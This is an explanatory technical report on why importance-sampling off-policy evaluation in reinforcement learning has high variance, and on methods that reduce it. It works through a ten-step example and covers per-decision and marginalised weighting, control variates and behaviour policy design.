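# Variance in importance-sampling off-policy evaluation and the methods that reduce it

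## Estimating a policy's value from another policy's data

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one decision rule would perform, using data produced by a different rule. It is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, and is closely related to work in medical statistics that compares treatment plans using past records. The standard method, importance sampling, weights the outcome of each recorded case by how much more or less often the new rule would have produced that case, then averages the weighted outcomes. The estimate is correct on average, but it can be very noisy, and the noise can grow exponentially with the number of decisions in a sequence. Much of the research aims to reduce this noise without giving up too much else.

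*Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search* (2017) describes the standard approach to evaluating a new policy as running it many times and averaging the results. This is often undesirable because a bad policy can do damage while it is being tested. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, give the examples of a website choosing which advertisement to show, a system suggesting treatments for patients, and a tutoring program choosing a curriculum for each student. A bad policy can waste money on the website and harm patients in the clinic, so the operator would like a decent estimate of its value before deploying it. Running the new policy can also be impractical. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a randomised trial of its puzzle-selection policy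 would have been preferable but presented too many difficulties. The evaluation instead relied partly on importance sampling, using the known choice probabilities of the policy that Chess.com had deployed.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the first HeartSteps trial, which enrolled 44 sedentary adults. At five moments a day for 42 days, the trial sent each available participant an activity suggestion by mobile phone with probability 0.6. Statisticians later used the records to evaluate rules that the trial never ran, such as sending a suggestion only when the person was at home or at work. They estimated that this rule would add roughly 55 steps in the half hour after each decision, compared with sending nothing. But the 95% interval for the difference included zero, so the data did not show whether the rule would help.

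### Terms

Each decision is based on information called the *state* (such as a patient's chart) and results in an *action* (such as a dose). A numerical *reward* follows, and then a new state. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state; π(a | s) is the probability that policy π takes action a in state s. A *trajectory* is the full record of the states, actions and rewards in one run. The *horizon*, H, is the number of decisions in a trajectory.

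The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. Many authors shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which changes none of the arguments below. The *value* of a policy π, V(π), is its expected return, the average over infinitely many runs. The *Q-function*, Q(s, a), is the expected future reward after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of one policy, the *target policy* π, from data generated by another, the *behaviour policy* b. People who work on recommendation and advertising usually call b the *logging policy*.

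### The ten-step example

This report uses the same small example for all the methods. It has a single state, in which a policy chooses between two actions ten times. The first action always earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0, with no discounting. The target policy takes the first action with probability 0.8, and the behaviour policy takes it with probability 0.5.

The return is then the number of times the first action is chosen. Under the target policy its mean is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the true value is 8. Its variance is 10 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.6, which is a natural benchmark because it is the variance per trajectory when the target policy can be run directly. Under the behaviour policy the mean return is 5, so the average of the logged returns converges to 5 as the amount of data grows.

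A second version adds independent noise, with mean 0 and variance 1, to every reward. The target policy's value stays at 8, and the variance of its return rises to 1.6 + 10 = 11.6. The Q-function is the same in both versions. At the first of the ten decisions, the first action has a value of 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2 and the second has a value of 7.2.

The probabilities come from an experiment in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000), which evaluated an 80/20 target policy using 50/50 data in 100 randomly generated environments with 100 states each. Using only one state lets us compute everything by hand, but it leaves out the effect of actions on the next state.

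### Reweighting one decision

The idea predates reinforcement learning. In 1952, Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson corrected for surveys that reach some people more often than others by weighting each answer by the inverse of the respondent's chance of selection. A household with a 1 in 100 chance counts as 100 households, and one with a 1 in 10 chance counts as 10. Off-policy evaluation weights actions in the same way.

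Take one decision in state s, and let r(s, a) be the average reward for action a. The value of the target policy there is

V(π) = Σₐ π(a | s) × r(s, a).

Multiply and divide each term by b(a | s), and nothing changes:

V(π) = Σₐ b(a | s) × (π(a | s) / b(a | s)) × r(s, a) = E_b(ρ × r).

Here ρ = π(a | s) / b(a | s) is the *importance ratio*, and E_b is the average over actions that the behaviour policy takes, so logged data can estimate it. With n logged decisions, the estimate is the sum of ρ × r divided by n. This is called *inverse propensity scoring*, where the propensity is the probability with which the behaviour policy took the action. Averaging over states needs no further correction, because a one-off decision cannot affect which state it starts from.

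*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) describes importance sampling as correcting the wrong proportions of actions in historical data. Suppose the target policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, while the logging policy chose each with probability 0.5. The importance ratios are then 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 for the first action and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 for the second. If the log holds 50 decisions of each kind, weighting counts the first action 50 × 1.6 = 80 times and the second 50 × 0.4 = 20 times, which is the mix the target policy would have produced.

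### Reweighting a whole trajectory

When there are many decisions, we can treat the entire trajectory as one draw and weight it by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. We can compute this ratio from the policies' action probabilities alone, even though a trajectory's probability also depends on how the world responds to each action. Nobody knows, for example, the exact probability that a patient in one condition, given one drug, will be in some other condition tomorrow. But that probability is the same under both policies, so it cancels in the ratio.

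Write d(s₁) for the probability of the starting state and T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) for the *transition probability*, the chance that the next state follows from the current state and action. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the probability of a trajectory τ as the product

P_π(τ) = d(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × T(s₃ | s₂, a₂) × …

For the behaviour policy, replace π by b and leave the rest alone. The environment responds to the action, whichever policy picked it, so d and every T are the same in both products. Divide one by the other and they all cancel:

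W(τ) = P_π(τ) / P_b(τ) = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_H.

This leaves the product of the importance ratios, the *trajectory weight*, which contains only the two policies' action probabilities. The random part of the rewards cancels for the same reason. *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (2026) notes that the probability of a trajectory stopping at a given point also cancels, so trajectories may differ in length. The cancellation still works when the next state depends on more than the current state, if the ratios use the whole recorded history in place of the state, as Rawat writes them.

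The multiply-and-divide step then works as it did for one decision. With G(τ) for the return,

V(π) = Σ P_π(τ) × G(τ) = Σ P_b(τ) × W(τ) × G(τ) = E_b(W × G),

where the sums run over all possible trajectories. The average of W × G over n logged trajectories is *ordinary importance sampling*.

In the ten-step example, a trajectory that takes the first action k times has weight 1.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰⁻ᵏ. A particular sequence that takes the first action eight times has probability 1/1024, or about 0.00098, under the behaviour policy and about 0.0067 under the target policy. Its weight is the ratio of these probabilities, 1.6⁸ × 0.4² ≈ 6.87. In a large log, the sequence appears about once in every 1,024 trajectories, and each appearance counts nearly seven times.

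*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) describes importance weighting of health records as picking out the patients whose treatment happened to match what the new policy recommends. This is literally true if the target policy is deterministic, because a single departure from its recommendations makes one ratio zero, and therefore the whole weight zero.

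### What has to hold

The derivation divides by b(a | s), so the behaviour policy must have some chance of taking any action that the target policy might take. Formally, b(a | s) > 0 wherever π(a | s) > 0. This condition is called *overlap*, though Thomas and Brunskill call it absolute continuity and Rawat calls it positivity. Precup and colleagues make the stronger requirement that the behaviour policy give every action a non-zero probability in every state.

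Without overlap, more data does not help. If the behaviour policy in the example only ever took the second action, every logged return would be 0 and the estimate would always be 0, while the true value is 8. A behaviour policy that took the first action one time in a thousand would only just satisfy overlap, and the importance ratio for that action would be 800. Rawat therefore distinguishes overlap from the practical condition that the behaviour probabilities stay well away from zero.

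The analyst also has to know b. If software made the choices and recorded its probabilities, b is known. If doctors made them, the analyst has to estimate b from the same records. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) points out that the extent of overlap is then also unknown, and that somebody with medical expertise has to judge whether the estimate is believable. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) describes a similar problem with student records and urges people who collect such data to build in deliberate exploration and to publish a description of the behaviour policy along with the data.

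The last requirement is *ignorability*, which means that nothing outside the record influences both the action and the outcome. Violations cannot be detected from the data alone. Rawat gives a made-up example in which an operator can keep or replace an engine, and a hidden quality grade affects both the operator's choice and the rate of wear. The target policy's true value from the low-mileage state is 5.34, but an analyst who takes the logged transitions at face value gets 4.74. Importance weights that omitted the grade would lead to error for the same reason. When a computer draws the action at random with known probabilities, as in HeartSteps, ignorability holds by design. For hospital records it is an assumption, and I suspect it is the weakest one in most medical applications.

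### Bias, variance and mean squared error

An estimate V̂ computed from random data is itself random. Its *bias* is the gap between its average and the truth, E(V̂) − V(π), and an estimator with zero bias is *unbiased*. Its *variance* measures how much it scatters around its own average. The *mean squared error* is the average squared distance from the truth, and it splits neatly:

mean squared error = variance + bias².

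The variance of an average over n independent trajectories is the variance of a single trajectory's contribution divided by n, so it is convenient to compare variance per trajectory.

Ordinary importance sampling is unbiased when the conditions above hold, but an unbiased method need not be the most accurate one. In the ten-step example, always guessing 7, whatever the data, gives a bias of −1, no variance, and a mean squared error of 1. A single run of the target policy has a higher mean squared error, 1.6, but averaging two runs lowers it to 0.8.

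The guess also never improves, whereas a *consistent* estimator converges to the true value, with probability one, as the data grow without limit. A consistent estimator can still be biased at every sample size. Thomas and Brunskill argue that an estimator should be consistent when the aim is an accurate number, and that accepting a little bias is often worthwhile if it greatly reduces variance. They concede that unbiasedness can matter a good deal to someone who needs a guaranteed confidence bound on the new policy's value.

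### Control variates

Some variance comes out for free. Suppose X is an unbiased estimate, and C is another random quantity, computed from the same data, whose mean c we know exactly. Then

X′ = X − β × (C − c)

has the same mean as X for any fixed number β, because C − c averages to zero. C is a *control variate*. If X and C tend to err in the same direction, subtracting the known error in C removes part of the unknown error in X. The variance becomes

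Var(X′) = Var(X) − 2β × Cov(X, C) + β² × Var(C),

where Cov, the covariance, measures how far the two move together. The best choice is β = Cov(X, C) / Var(C), which leaves Var(X) × (1 − κ²), with κ the correlation between X and C. A correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance.

The importance weights can serve as a control variate because their mean under the behaviour policy is exactly 1. For a single decision from the example, without reward noise, the weighted reward ρ × r is 1.6 or 0 with equal chance, so its mean is 0.8 and its variance 0.64. The ratio ρ is 1.6 or 0.4, with mean 1 and variance 0.36. The covariance is 0.48, so the best β is 4/3. The corrected estimate is then 0.8 whichever action the log contains, so its variance is zero.

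When rewards are noisy, the same correction removes only part of the variance. With noise of variance 1, the weighted reward has variance 2.00, and the correction reduces it only to 1.36. The remaining variance is the noise variance multiplied by the average squared ratio, (1.6² + 0.4²) / 2, and no control variate built from the actions alone can reduce it.

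## Why the variance grows with the length of the trajectory

The noise in importance sampling begins with a single decision. The ratio ρ averages 1 under the behaviour policy, so its variance is its mean square, or *second moment*, minus 1. In one state, that second moment is

E_b(ρ²) = Σₐ b(a) × (π(a) / b(a))² = Σₐ π(a)² / b(a) = 1 + χ²(π ‖ b).

The last term is the *chi-square divergence*, Σₐ (π(a) − b(a))² / b(a), which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when the policies are identical. It becomes very large when the behaviour policy rarely takes an action that the target policy favours, because b(a) is in the denominator. In the ten-step example it is 0.3² / 0.5 + 0.3² / 0.5 = 0.36, so the second moment is 1.36.

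The same identity holds for whole trajectories, so the variance of the trajectory weight equals the chi-square divergence between the two distributions of trajectories. *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient* (Paczolay, Papini and colleagues, 2026) uses the identity in this form.

### Multiplying over steps

In the ten-step example the ten choices are independent, so the second moment of the product is the product of the second moments, which is 1.36¹⁰ ≈ 21.6. With 50 decisions, the second moment is about 4.75 million. If the behaviour policy instead took the first action only 20% of the time, the reverse of the target policy, the ratios would be 4 and 0.25. The second moment would then be 3.25 per step and about 131,000 over ten steps.

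With many states the growth is less regular, but the mechanism is the same. Each further decision multiplies the squared weight, on average, by the second moment of the ratio in the state reached. If that second moment is at least 1.1 in every state, the second moment of the weight is at least 1.1ᴴ. Decisions on which the two policies agree have a ratio of 1 and leave the weight unchanged, so the growth depends on how often the policies differ. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) uses this fact for policies built from *options*, multi-step routines such as navigating to a fixed place. If the target policy changes only one three-step routine, and each trajectory uses it once, the effective horizon is three, however long the trajectory.

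In the ten-step example, the weighted return W × G under ordinary importance sampling has a mean square of about 1,929. Subtracting the squared value, 64, gives a variance of about 1,865 per trajectory, compared with 1.6 when the target policy runs directly. Matching the accuracy of one target run therefore takes nearly 1,200 logged trajectories. With reward noise, the variances are 2,082 and 11.6, a ratio of about 180.

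Most of this comes from the one sequence of actions that takes the first action all ten times. It occurs with probability 1/1,024, has a weight of 1.6¹⁰ ≈ 110 and a weighted return of about 1,100, and accounts for 61% of the mean square.

### Weights that average 1 but shrink to zero

The mean weight is 1 at every horizon, but almost every individual weight shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows. In the example, a typical trajectory has equal numbers of 1.6 and 0.4 ratios. Each pair multiplies to 0.64, so the typical weight is 0.8ᴴ, which is about 0.11 after ten decisions and 0.000014 after 50. A few very large weights keep the mean at 1. At 50 decisions, fewer than 1% of logged trajectories have a weight above 1, but on average these account for 98.6% of the total weight.

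Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2020), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, prove that this holds in general. Their result uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, another measure of the distance between distributions, which is the average of log(b / π) over the actions that the behaviour policy takes. Let c be the average of this divergence over the states that the behaviour policy visits in the long run. If the policies differ, and the behaviour policy's state-action process settles into a stable long-run pattern, then W^(1/H) converges to e⁻ᶜ with probability one. In the example, e⁻ᶜ is exactly 0.8. W and the weighted return therefore both go to zero with probability one, even though the expected value of the weighted return is always V(π).

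The two statements are compatible because the estimate approaches the true value as the number of trajectories grows with the horizon fixed, and approaches zero as the horizon grows with the number of trajectories fixed.

As a result, the standard error measured from a log can be much too small. A log of 50 trajectories from the ten-step example has a 58% chance of containing none that take the first action nine or ten times. In such logs the estimate averages about 4.6 and the measured standard error is about 1.6. With those figures, an interval of two standard errors on either side of the estimate ends at about 7.8, short of the true value, 8. The real standard error, √(1,865 / 50), is about 6.1. The measured one is too small because the missing trajectories create most of the variance.

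### Effective sample size

A common diagnostic is the *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ².

The effective sample size equals n if all n weights are the same and is close to 1 if one weight dominates. For 100 single decisions, 50 of each action, the weights sum to 100 and their squares sum to 50 × 2.56 + 50 × 0.16 = 136. The effective sample size is 100² / 136 ≈ 73.5, so the 100 decisions are equivalent to about 74 equally weighted ones.

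In a large log, the sum of the weights is close to n and the sum of their squares is close to n × E_b(W²), so the effective sample size is roughly n / (1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the trajectory distributions. The table applies this formula to the example at several horizons, without reward noise.

| Decisions | Typical weight | Second moment of the weight | Effective size of 1,000 trajectories | Variance, ordinary importance sampling | Variance, running the target policy |
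|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.36 | 735 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 21.6 | 46 | 1,865 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 469 | 2.1 | 166,000 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 0.000014 | 4.75 million | 0.0002 | 10.5 billion | 8 |

The 0.0002 in the last row is a theoretical figure, since the formula never gives less than 1 when applied to real weights. Like the standard error, the formula can also make a poor log look better than it is. If five trajectories took the first action 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 times, their weights would be about 0.007, 0.027, 0.11, 0.43 and 6.87, and the effective sample size would be 1.17. Removing the last trajectory, the only one that resembles typical behaviour under the target policy, raises the effective sample size to 1.65. A low value is therefore a reliable warning, but a high value is only weak evidence that the log is adequate.

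The formula also ignores the rewards. An effective size of 46 in 1,000 implies a variance of about 1.6 × 21.6 ≈ 35 per trajectory, but ordinary importance sampling has a variance of 1,865. It is larger because ordinary importance sampling multiplies the entire return by the weight, including the part that hardly varies. Even if every return were exactly 8, the estimate would have a variance of 64 × 20.6 ≈ 1,321 per trajectory.

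### Exponential bounds

Liu and colleagues bound the variance of ordinary importance sampling from both sides, for rewards between 0 and 1. The upper bound needs only a limit M² on the second moment of the ratio in every state:

Var(W × G) ≤ H² × M²ᴴ − V(π)².

With M² = 1.36 and ten decisions, this gives 2,101, not far above the true 1,865.

The lower bound needs stronger assumptions. The behaviour policy's process must keep returning to every part of the state space without falling into a fixed cycle, a property called Harris ergodicity. A *drift condition* must also hold, under which the process tends to move back towards a core region whenever it strays. Finally, the logarithm of the ratio must be bounded, so no ratio can be zero or arbitrarily large. Then, beyond some horizon,

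Var(W × G) ≥ (V(π)² / 4) × exp(H × c² / (8 × c₁² × ‖B‖)) − V(π)²,

where c is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from before, and c₁ and ‖B‖ are constants tied to the drift condition.

Let Y be the weighted return of one trajectory and p the probability that Y exceeds half the true value, V/2. Outcomes below V/2 contribute at most V/2 to the mean. Outcomes above V/2 must supply the rest, so their average is at least V / (2p). The mean square of Y is then at least p × (V / 2p)² = V² / (4p). Because the logarithm of the weight stays close to −c × H, p is exponentially small in H, which makes this lower bound exponentially large.

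The lower bound is loose. In the ten-step example, its exponential term grows by at most about 1.3% per decision, while the actual growth is 36%, and the bound is negative until the horizon passes about 107. It still shows that exponential growth is normal for long trajectories and does not depend on a contrived problem.

Guo and colleagues give a contrived example in which the variance grows exponentially with the length of the trajectory, H. In each state of a chain of H states, the first action leads to the next state, and the second leads to a parallel chain that gives no reward. The only reward is 1, for taking the first action in the last state. The target policy always takes the first action, so its value is 1, while the behaviour policy chooses each action with probability 1/2. A logged trajectory therefore receives the reward with probability 1 / 2ᴴ, in which case its weight is 2ᴴ.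 Every other trajectory has a weight of zero. The variance of the estimate from n trajectories is therefore (2ᴴ − 1) / n.

With 50 decisions per trajectory, a log of a billion trajectories would almost certainly contain no success, so the estimate and its measured standard error would both be 0. Weighting each reward separately does not help here because the only reward comes at the end, and Guo and colleagues show that weighted importance sampling can also need on the order of 2ᴴ trajectories. In some problems, every unbiased estimator has variance that grows exponentially with the trajectory's length.

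### When the variance is infinite

With a finite set of actions and overlap, the variance may be astronomical but it is at least finite. With continuous actions, such as a steering angle or a dose, it can be infinite after a single decision. Paczolay and colleagues give the example of two Gaussian policies with the same mean and different standard deviations, σ_π for the target and σ_b for the behaviour policy. The second moment of the ratio is the integral of π(a)² / b(a). Measuring a from the shared mean, the integrand is proportional to

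exp(−a² / σ_π² + a² / (2σ_b²)).

This dies away at large a only if σ_π² < 2σ_b². In that case the variance of the ratio is

σ_b² / (σ_π × √(2σ_b² − σ_π²)) − 1,

and otherwise it is infinite. With σ_b = 1, a target standard deviation of 1.2 gives a variance of 0.11, and 1.4 gives 2.57. At √2 ≈ 1.414 and above, the variance is infinite. Overlap holds throughout, since both densities are positive everywhere. The estimate is still unbiased and still converges, but its error no longer shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n, and a standard error computed from the log estimates a quantity that does not exist.

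The variance can be infinite if the behaviour policy is narrower than the target, but not if it is wider. A difference in means has a less drastic effect. If the two policies have equal standard deviations and means one standard deviation apart, the second moment of the importance weight is e ≈ 2.72 for one decision, which compounds to about 22,000 over ten.

One remedy is *defensive importance sampling*, which Paczolay and colleagues bring to policy-gradient training, where a policy is improved by following an estimated slope of its value. The evaluator runs the target policy for a fraction α of the trajectories and then weights every trajectory against the mixture of the two policies. The new weight is W / ((1 − α) + α × W), which can never exceed 1/α at any horizon. With α = 0.1 in the ten-step example, the second moment of the weight falls from 21.6 to 4.7, and the variance of the estimate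 falls from 1,865 to about 300. However, averaging only the 10% of trajectories from the target policy gives a variance of 16 per logged trajectory, so in this example the analyst would do better to discard the off-policy data.

### Choosing the behaviour policy

So far the behaviour policy has been whichever policy produced the log. Importance sampling is not inherently noisier than running the target policy. As *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search* points out, it began as a way to reduce variance, and it is noisy in reinforcement learning because circumstances usually dictate the behaviour policy.

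*Behaviour Policy Optimization* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) illustrates the original use of importance sampling with the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 4. Direct sampling produces a value above 4 about once in 31,600 draws. A normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4 produces one about once in 44 draws, and each of these values has a weight below 0.005. This makes the variance of the estimate more than 200 times lower.

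For one decision, the best possible behaviour policy is known exactly. Let q(a) be the average reward for action a. The variance is smallest if the behaviour policy takes each action with probability proportional to π(a) × |q(a)|. If no reward is negative, this probability is π(a) × q(a) / V, and the weighted reward is

(π(a) / b(a)) × q(a) = V,

whichever action comes up. Suppose the 80/20 target policy earns 3 for the first action and 1 for the second, so that V = 2.6. The best behaviour policy takes them with probabilities 12/13 and 1/13. The weighted rewards are then (0.8 × 13/12) × 3 = 2.6 and (0.2 × 13) × 1 = 2.6, and the variance is zero. Running the target policy has a variance of 0.64.

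In the running example, where the rewards are 1 and 0, the best behaviour policy always takes the first action, so the weighted reward is always 0.8. This policy breaks the overlap condition but causes no bias, because the action it skips has a reward of 0. Goodall and colleagues, following the statistician Art Owen, state the weaker requirement that the behaviour policy may skip an action only if π(a) × q(a) is zero. If some rewards are positive and others negative, even the best behaviour policy leaves some variance.

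Finding the ideal behaviour policy requires q, and anyone who knows q can calculate V without collecting any data. The result is still useful because a rough guess at q may lower the variance, and errors in the guess cause no bias as long as the weights use the true action probabilities and the overlap requirement holds.

*Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search* proves that a zero-variance behaviour policy exists if all returns are positive and the environment is deterministic. This policy produces each trajectory with G / V times its probability under the target policy, so the weight is V / G and every weighted return equals V. In the ten-step example, it takes the first action with probability 0.8 × 8.2 / 8 = 0.82 at the first decision, close to the target policy's 0.8, and then adjusts according to the rewards earned so far. It never produces a trajectory with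 no reward, so the example's zero return adds no variance. The 50/50 policy has a variance of 1,865 because it is far from this ideal policy.

The same paper searches for a good behaviour policy by gradient descent on the variance, which makes trajectories with large squared weighted returns more likely. *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Offline Data Informed Behavior Policy Design* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaces this search with a formula for the best action probabilities at the current step, assuming the target policy takes over afterwards. These probabilities are proportional to π(a | s) × √E(G² | s, a), where G is the return from that step on. The expected squared return obeys the same kind of recursion as a Q-function, with the reward r replaced by 2 × r × Q − r². Standard methods can therefore learn it from old logs, including logs from unknown policies, without a model of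 the environment. The resulting policy then generates new trajectories, which are used to compute the estimate.

In a grid world with 27,000 combinations of position and time, this method needed 540 steps of new interaction to match the accuracy of 1,200 steps with the target policy. It needed 420 when it had more old data to learn from. The best earlier design needed 990. In a task that assigns arriving customers to limited resources, the variance was 42% to 49% lower than with the target policy.

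Liu, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Doubly Optimal Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, choose the behaviour policy together with a control variate, which is an estimate of the Q-function. In the larger grid world, the variance fell to 28% of that from running the target policy, compared with 48% for the designed behaviour policy alone and 54% for the control variate alone. In simulated robot tasks, between 225 and 492 episodes matched the accuracy of 1,000 target-policy episodes. These savings count only new interaction, not the collection of the old data. When the old data are very scarce, they recommend running the target policy instead. They also note that the earlier gradient search needed step sizes that differed by a factor of up to 100,000 between environments.

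Goodall and colleagues applied the idea during training, where the target policy keeps changing. They added a designed behaviour policy to PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, and tested it on simulated robots. On a four-legged robot, the average return rose from 1,106 to between 1,287 and 1,690, depending on the settings. Gains elsewhere were less consistent, and one setting did slightly worse than plain PPO on one task. The implementation capped the importance ratios, so its estimates were no longer guaranteed to be unbiased.

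Designing the data collection requires the ability to collect new data, which rules out most work with hospital records. It can also backfire if the design relies on a wrong model of the environment. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation*, trained behaviour policies in a simulator and then altered its transition probabilities to make each method's variance as large as possible. The variance of two earlier designs, including the gradient search, increased more than that of running the target policy. Chen and colleagues instead train the behaviour policy against the worst transitions within a range that the user sets. Their method had the smallest increase of the four methods in both test problems, randomly generated environments and inventory management.

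## Weighting each reward instead of the whole trajectory

Ordinary importance sampling multiplies every reward by the ratios of all the decisions in the trajectory, including those made after the reward. Later decisions cannot change an earlier reward, so their ratios only add noise. *Per-decision importance sampling*, which Precup and colleagues proposed in 2000, leaves those ratios out.

To see that this causes no bias, start with the last ratio in the trajectory. Given everything that happened before the last decision, its average under the behaviour policy is

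Σₐ b(a | s_H) × (π(a | s_H) / b(a | s_H)) = Σₐ π(a | s_H) = 1.

For any earlier reward, averaging over the last action therefore removes ρ_H. The same step then removes the ratio before it, and so on back to the decision that produced the reward. Write Wₜ = ρ₁ × … × ρₜ for the product of the ratios up to decision t. Then E_b(W × rₜ) = E_b(Wₜ × rₜ), and each logged trajectory contributes

W₁ × r₁ + W₂ × r₂ + … + W_H × r_H.

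Suppose we shorten the ten-step example to three decisions, and a trajectory contains the first action, then the second, then the first. The running weights are 1.6, 0.64 and 1.024, and the rewards are 1, 0 and 1. Per-decision weighting gives 1.6 + 1.024 = 2.624, while ordinary importance sampling gives 2 × 1.024 = 2.048.

In the full example, per-decision weighting lowers the variance per trajectory from 1,865 to 279, or from 2,082 to 357 with reward noise. The second moment of the first reward's weight drops from 21.6 to 1.36, but the tenth reward is still multiplied by all ten ratios. The variance of both estimators therefore eventually grows by about 36% per decision. At long horizons, per-decision weighting lowers the variance by a factor of about H²/22. At 50 decisions this factor is 114, and the remaining variance is 92 million.

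Discounting matters here because it shrinks the late rewards, which have the noisiest weights. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill prove that the variance of per-decision importance sampling grows no faster than H² if the largest possible ratio times the discount factor is at most 1. The largest ratio in the example is 1.6, so the discount factor would have to be 0.625 or less. A direct calculation for this example gives a milder limit. The variance stays bounded as the horizon grows if the discount factor is below about 0.857, but that still means caring about only the next seven decisions or so. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill also prove that the variance is still exponential when the discount factor is close to 1 and the rewards do not fade away.

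Per-decision weights can also be updated one step at a time as a trajectory unfolds, which is the form that eligibility traces use.

### Replacing a weight by its average

Dropping the later ratios amounts to replacing the trajectory weight by its average, given the history up to the reward. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill call the general idea *conditional importance sampling*. Let φ be some summary of the trajectory such that, once φ is known, the weight W carries no further information about the return G. Then W can be replaced by its average given φ, with no bias, and

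Var(G × E(W | φ)) = Var(G × W) − E(G² × Var(W | φ)).

The last term is never negative, so the replacement cannot increase the variance. This standard simulation technique is called conditional Monte Carlo.

Methods for off-policy evaluation usually go a step further and choose a different summary φₜ for each reward. If φₜ is the whole history up to step t, the averaged weight is Wₜ, and the estimator is per-decision importance sampling. If φₜ is only the current state and action, the estimator is *marginalised importance sampling*, and its weight is

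E(Wₜ | sₜ, aₜ) = dₜ^π(sₜ, aₜ) / dₜ^b(sₜ, aₜ),

where dₜ^π(s, a) is the probability that the target policy is in state s and takes action a at step t, and dₜ^b is the same for the behaviour policy. Each logged trajectory that reaches state s arrived by some path, with a weight equal to the path's probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. Averaging over paths as the behaviour policy takes them cancels the denominators. What remains is the target policy's total probability of reaching s, divided by the behaviour policy's. Multiplying by the ratio for the current action, ρₜ, gives the marginalised weight.

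The ten-step example has only one state, which both policies always occupy, so the marginalised weight is ρₜ. The ten weighted rewards are independent. Without reward noise, each has a variance of 0.64, so the total is 6.4 per trajectory, and four logged trajectories estimate the target policy's value as precisely as one run of that policy. Reward noise raises the total to 20. The table gives the variance per trajectory without reward noise.

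| Decisions | Ordinary | Per-decision | Marginalised | Running the target policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 1,865 | 279 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 166,000 | 8,700 | 12.8 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 10.5 billion | 92 million | 32 | 8 |

The example flatters marginalised weighting. The visitation ratio is exactly 1 and requires no estimation, and no decision affects a later state.

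Conditioning on a summary of the trajectory does not always reduce variance. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill show that conditioning on the reward, with the averaged weight fitted to the logged data by linear regression, gives exactly the ordinary importance sampling estimate.

### A case where the order reverses

Using fewer ratios does not always reduce variance. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill show this with a two-decision problem. It is equivalent to the ten-step example cut down to two steps, with a target policy that takes the rewarded action with probability 0.4 instead of 0.8. The behaviour policy is still 50/50, so the ratio is 0.8 for the rewarded action and 1.2 for the other. The true value is 0.8, and the four possible trajectories are equally likely in the log.

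| First decision | Second decision | Ordinary | Per-decision | Marginalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rewarded | rewarded | 1.28 | 1.44 | 1.60 |
| rewarded | unrewarded | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| unrewarded | rewarded | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| unrewarded | unrewarded | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Variance** | | **0.2304** | **0.2688** | **0.32** |

The marginalised estimator uses the exact ratio here, so its higher variance has nothing to do with estimation error.

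The guarantee from conditional Monte Carlo applies to each weighted reward separately, but the estimate is a sum of weighted rewards, and its variance also includes twice the covariance of each pair. In this problem the variances of the two weighted rewards do fall, adding up to 0.3456 for ordinary importance sampling, 0.3328 for per-decision weighting and 0.32 for marginalised weighting. But the covariance terms contribute −0.1152, −0.064 and 0 respectively, so the total variance rises from 0.2304 to 0.2688 to 0.32.

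The covariance is negative because the target policy takes the rewarded action less often than the behaviour policy does. A trajectory with two rewards has the lowest weight, 0.64, which partly offsets its high return. Shortening the weights removes some of this offset, and marginalised weighting removes all of it.

Liu, Bacon and Brunskill give conditions that rule out such reversals. Per-decision weighting is at least as good as ordinary importance sampling if trajectories with large weights also tend to have large weighted rewards. They expect this condition to hold when the target policy is close to optimal, and it holds in the ten-step example, whose target policy favours the rewarded action. Marginalised weighting is at least as good as per-decision weighting if, for every pair of steps, the covariance between the weighted rewards is no higher with marginalised weights. Neither condition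 is easy to check from a log. Two more of their two-step problems rank the estimators differently, with variances of 0.12, 0.2448 and 0.2 in one and 0.5424, 0.4528 and 0.52 in the other.

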